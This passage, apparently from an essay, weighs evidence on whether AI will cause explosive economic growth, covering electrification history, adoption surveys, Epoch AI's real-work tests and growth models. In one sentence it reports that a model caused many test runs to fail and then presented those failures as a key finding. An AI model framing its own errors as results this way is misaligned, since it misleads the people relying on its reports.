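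Workers do move between tasks in Jones and Tonetti's simulations, so Binder's main objection applies to their formula more than to their forecasts. Those forecasts depend heavily on how quickly machines take over new tasks. Bayesian Investor expects earlier automation, so *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) forecasts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in the fastest Jones and Tonetti scenario it discusses.

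### Electricity and the redesign of factories

Firms also have to reorganize before they can make full use of a new technology. The best-known example comes from the economic historian Paul David (1990), in *The Dynamo and the Computer*. The first central power stations opened in the early 1880s, but American manufacturing saw a surge in productivity from electricity only in the 1920s, about forty years later. (Steam took about eighty years to have its largest effect in Britain.)

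In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned long overhead shafts, and belts carried the power down to each machine. Owners placed machines according to their distance from the shafts, often on several floors, and had to keep the whole system turning even when they needed only a few machines. When they first bought electric motors, many replaced the engine and kept the shafts, which saved little.

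The larger gains came from giving each machine its own motor. Owners could then arrange machines in the order the work was done, put them in lighter single-story buildings, and stop one without stopping the others. But this required a new layout and often a new building, and few owners wanted to scrap a factory that still worked. Architects and engineers also had to learn how to design the new plants.

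Redesigning factories explains only part of the forty-year delay. For the first half of that period, most factories had hardly begun to use electric power. In 1899, electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, and it took about two more decades to reach half. Electricity also became much cheaper around the First World War, so cost caused part of the delay, as it had with steam.

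A company that gives its staff a chatbot and changes nothing else is like a factory owner who replaced the engine and kept the shafts. Managers may have to change who approves work and which records the AI can use before they gain much. They can often do this without a new building, which is one reason to expect a shorter delay. Binder goes further and compares AI that can do any job to the arrival of skilled workers, whom firms already know how to employ. He thinks slow adoption would delay an industrial explosion by a few years at most. His comparison is persuasive for an AI that a manager can treat like a new employee, but today's models still need much more supervision.

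### How quickly people have adopted generative AI

Binder also points out that people have adopted generative AI faster than they adopted the personal computer or the internet. The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming found in a survey that about 40% of American adults had used it by August 2024, less than two years after ChatGPT came out. Personal computers took three years to reach 20%.

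The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor dispute the comparison in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) because it counts someone who tried a free chatbot once the same as someone who spent a month's pay on a computer. They prefer to measure how intensively people use the technology, and they argue that by this measure adoption may have been much slower than for the personal computer. In the same survey, generative AI assisted only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours. If it made people 25% more productive during those hours, total labor productivity would rise by 0.125% to 0.875%.

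Intensity is the better measure of how much AI has raised output so far. Access is more useful for judging how suddenly output could rise later, because people who already have an account can use a better model on the day it is released. Both measures undercount the work agents do, because an employee may spend five minutes giving instructions for work that takes an agent all night.

The survey is more than two years old, and use has probably become much heavier since, but an effect on company accounts was still hard to find in late 2026. *Margins stay flat outside big tech as workers gain leverage* (Linford, 2026) reports that the chief economist of the investment firm Apollo found flat profit margins and inflation-adjusted revenue per worker across 493 companies outside the seven largest technology firms. Flat margins alone are weak evidence that AI has had little effect, because competition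 can force companies to pass savings on to customers. Flat revenue per worker is stronger evidence, although it might have fallen without AI.

### Epoch AI's test on real work

Companies may also see little effect because the models aren't yet good enough to work alone. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) tested six models on tasks that Epoch AI's staff do. None met Epoch AI's standard for employees, including the two that scored highest on its index of AI capabilities.

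In an earlier round, described in *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks from five kinds of work, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and graded the results by the criteria they would apply to a colleague. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average. A person would still have had to reject or revise the results of every task, so the score doesn't mean the models could do 65% of the work.

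The models did better at coding and data analysis than at work that required judgment. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22% of test runs returned no answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing.

Running more copies would not reliably fix a mistake like that. Suppose a model produces acceptable work one time in ten, and its failures are independent. Twenty copies then have an 88% chance of producing at least one acceptable result, but somebody has to find it. If each result takes half an hour to check, checking all twenty takes ten hours, which may be longer than doing the task. Copies of one model also tend to make the same mistakes, because they have the same weights. If all twenty misunderstand the experiment, a vote among them will not reveal the mistake.

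Extra copies are much more useful when their work is easy to check. A program can test whether code runs or whether a formal proof is valid, so a company can generate a thousand attempts and keep one that passes. Most jobs have no such test. Mollick (2026) points out in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* that many jobs also include work away from the computer. He considers the newest Anthropic model almost as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks they do on a computer, but well behind people in important parts of many tasks.

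A modest improvement in a model's quality can greatly increase how much work people can hand over to it. If a task has ten steps and a model gets each one right 95% of the time, it completes the task without an error about 60% of the time. At 99% per step, it succeeds about 90% of the time. Epoch AI dropped one simple chart-making task from its test because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try, and now partly automates that step in its own work. When a new model becomes reliable enough to take on a task, the output of the chips already running could jump, at least where the firm has the other inputs the work requires.

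Epoch AI is a small research organization, and its tasks are not typical of the economy. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) covers eleven fields, including chip design, law and finance, and the best model scores 12%. But the benchmark is designed to be very hard, so that score is weak evidence of how well models do routine work.

### Broad automation or faster research

Ege Erdil forecasts an abrupt change, with the economy doubling every year or two, but he doesn't expect it to start with a surge in software research. In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (Erdil, 2025), his median estimate is about twenty years until AI can do all remote work. He expects growth to come from AI taking over jobs throughout the economy, with owners reinvesting the extra output in chips, power plants and other capital.

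Erdil and Matthew Barnett make the economic case in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*. Research and development has historically contributed only about 20% of labor productivity growth, according to the summary in *Will explosive growth stem primarily from AI R&D*. Erdil and Barnett add that research is harder to automate than it looks, because researchers need to act on their own initiative, work with images and other media, and keep track of long projects. An AI that could do all of that could also do most other jobs, which together are worth far more than research.

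This would tie growth closely to physical capital. But if AI could do all research before it could do most other jobs, even a short gap might matter, because research could advance a long way in that time. The historical 20% doesn't settle this either, because it comes from a time when the supply of researchers grew slowly.

Kan and colleagues disagree with Erdil about where AI revenue will come from at first. They expect the first trillion dollars to be concentrated in industries that can use leading models most profitably. They could be right about the early years even if Erdil is right about the longer run.

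In the forum post, the engineer questions whether capital has to accumulate slowly. Much of the cost of specialized equipment, such as the magnets in medical scanners, is skilled labor spread over a few units. If AI supplied that labor cheaply, the same spending would buy much more equipment. AI would help most with the cost of design and coordination, and less with deliveries or on-site construction.

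### Slow starts that compound

A small effect in the first few years would not rule out an abrupt change later. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model two feedback loops in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* In the first, advances in one sector make research in others more productive. In the second, higher output pays for more research. In their model, growth becomes explosive if the two loops together are strong enough to overcome the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

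In their simple simulation, AI does all software research but only 5% of the work in other sectors, yet income becomes infinite within six years. They find that bottlenecks don't overturn this result as long as AI takes over tasks quickly enough.

Jones and Tonetti provide an equation that shows how a feedback loop can start slowly. They use it as a rough guide to their own fast scenario:

dX/dt = g × X^Φ

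X is income, which starts at 1, g is the initial growth rate, and Φ measures the strength of the feedback. If Φ is 1, growth stays constant. With their values of 4.2% for g and 2.06 for Φ, growth rises as follows:

| Years from the start | Income | Yearly growth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 4.2% |
| 11 | 1.9 times | 8% |
| 16 | 3.2 times | 15% |
| 20 | 8 times | 38% |
| 22.5 | Infinite | Infinite |

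Growth takes about sixteen years to reach 15%, the cut-off for calling it abrupt, and then more than doubles in only about four years. Someone looking only at the first decade would see faster growth than usual but no explosion.

The six-year result from Davidson and colleagues depends on AI being able to do all software research, which it could not do in late 2026. Research might also run short of compute. A new leading-edge chip factory takes four or five years to build, so if a company started one when software research became fully automatic, the factory would produce chips for at most two of the six years. Until it opened, the extra research would have to raise output mainly through existing factories, the chips they could make, and equipment that people could build more quickly.
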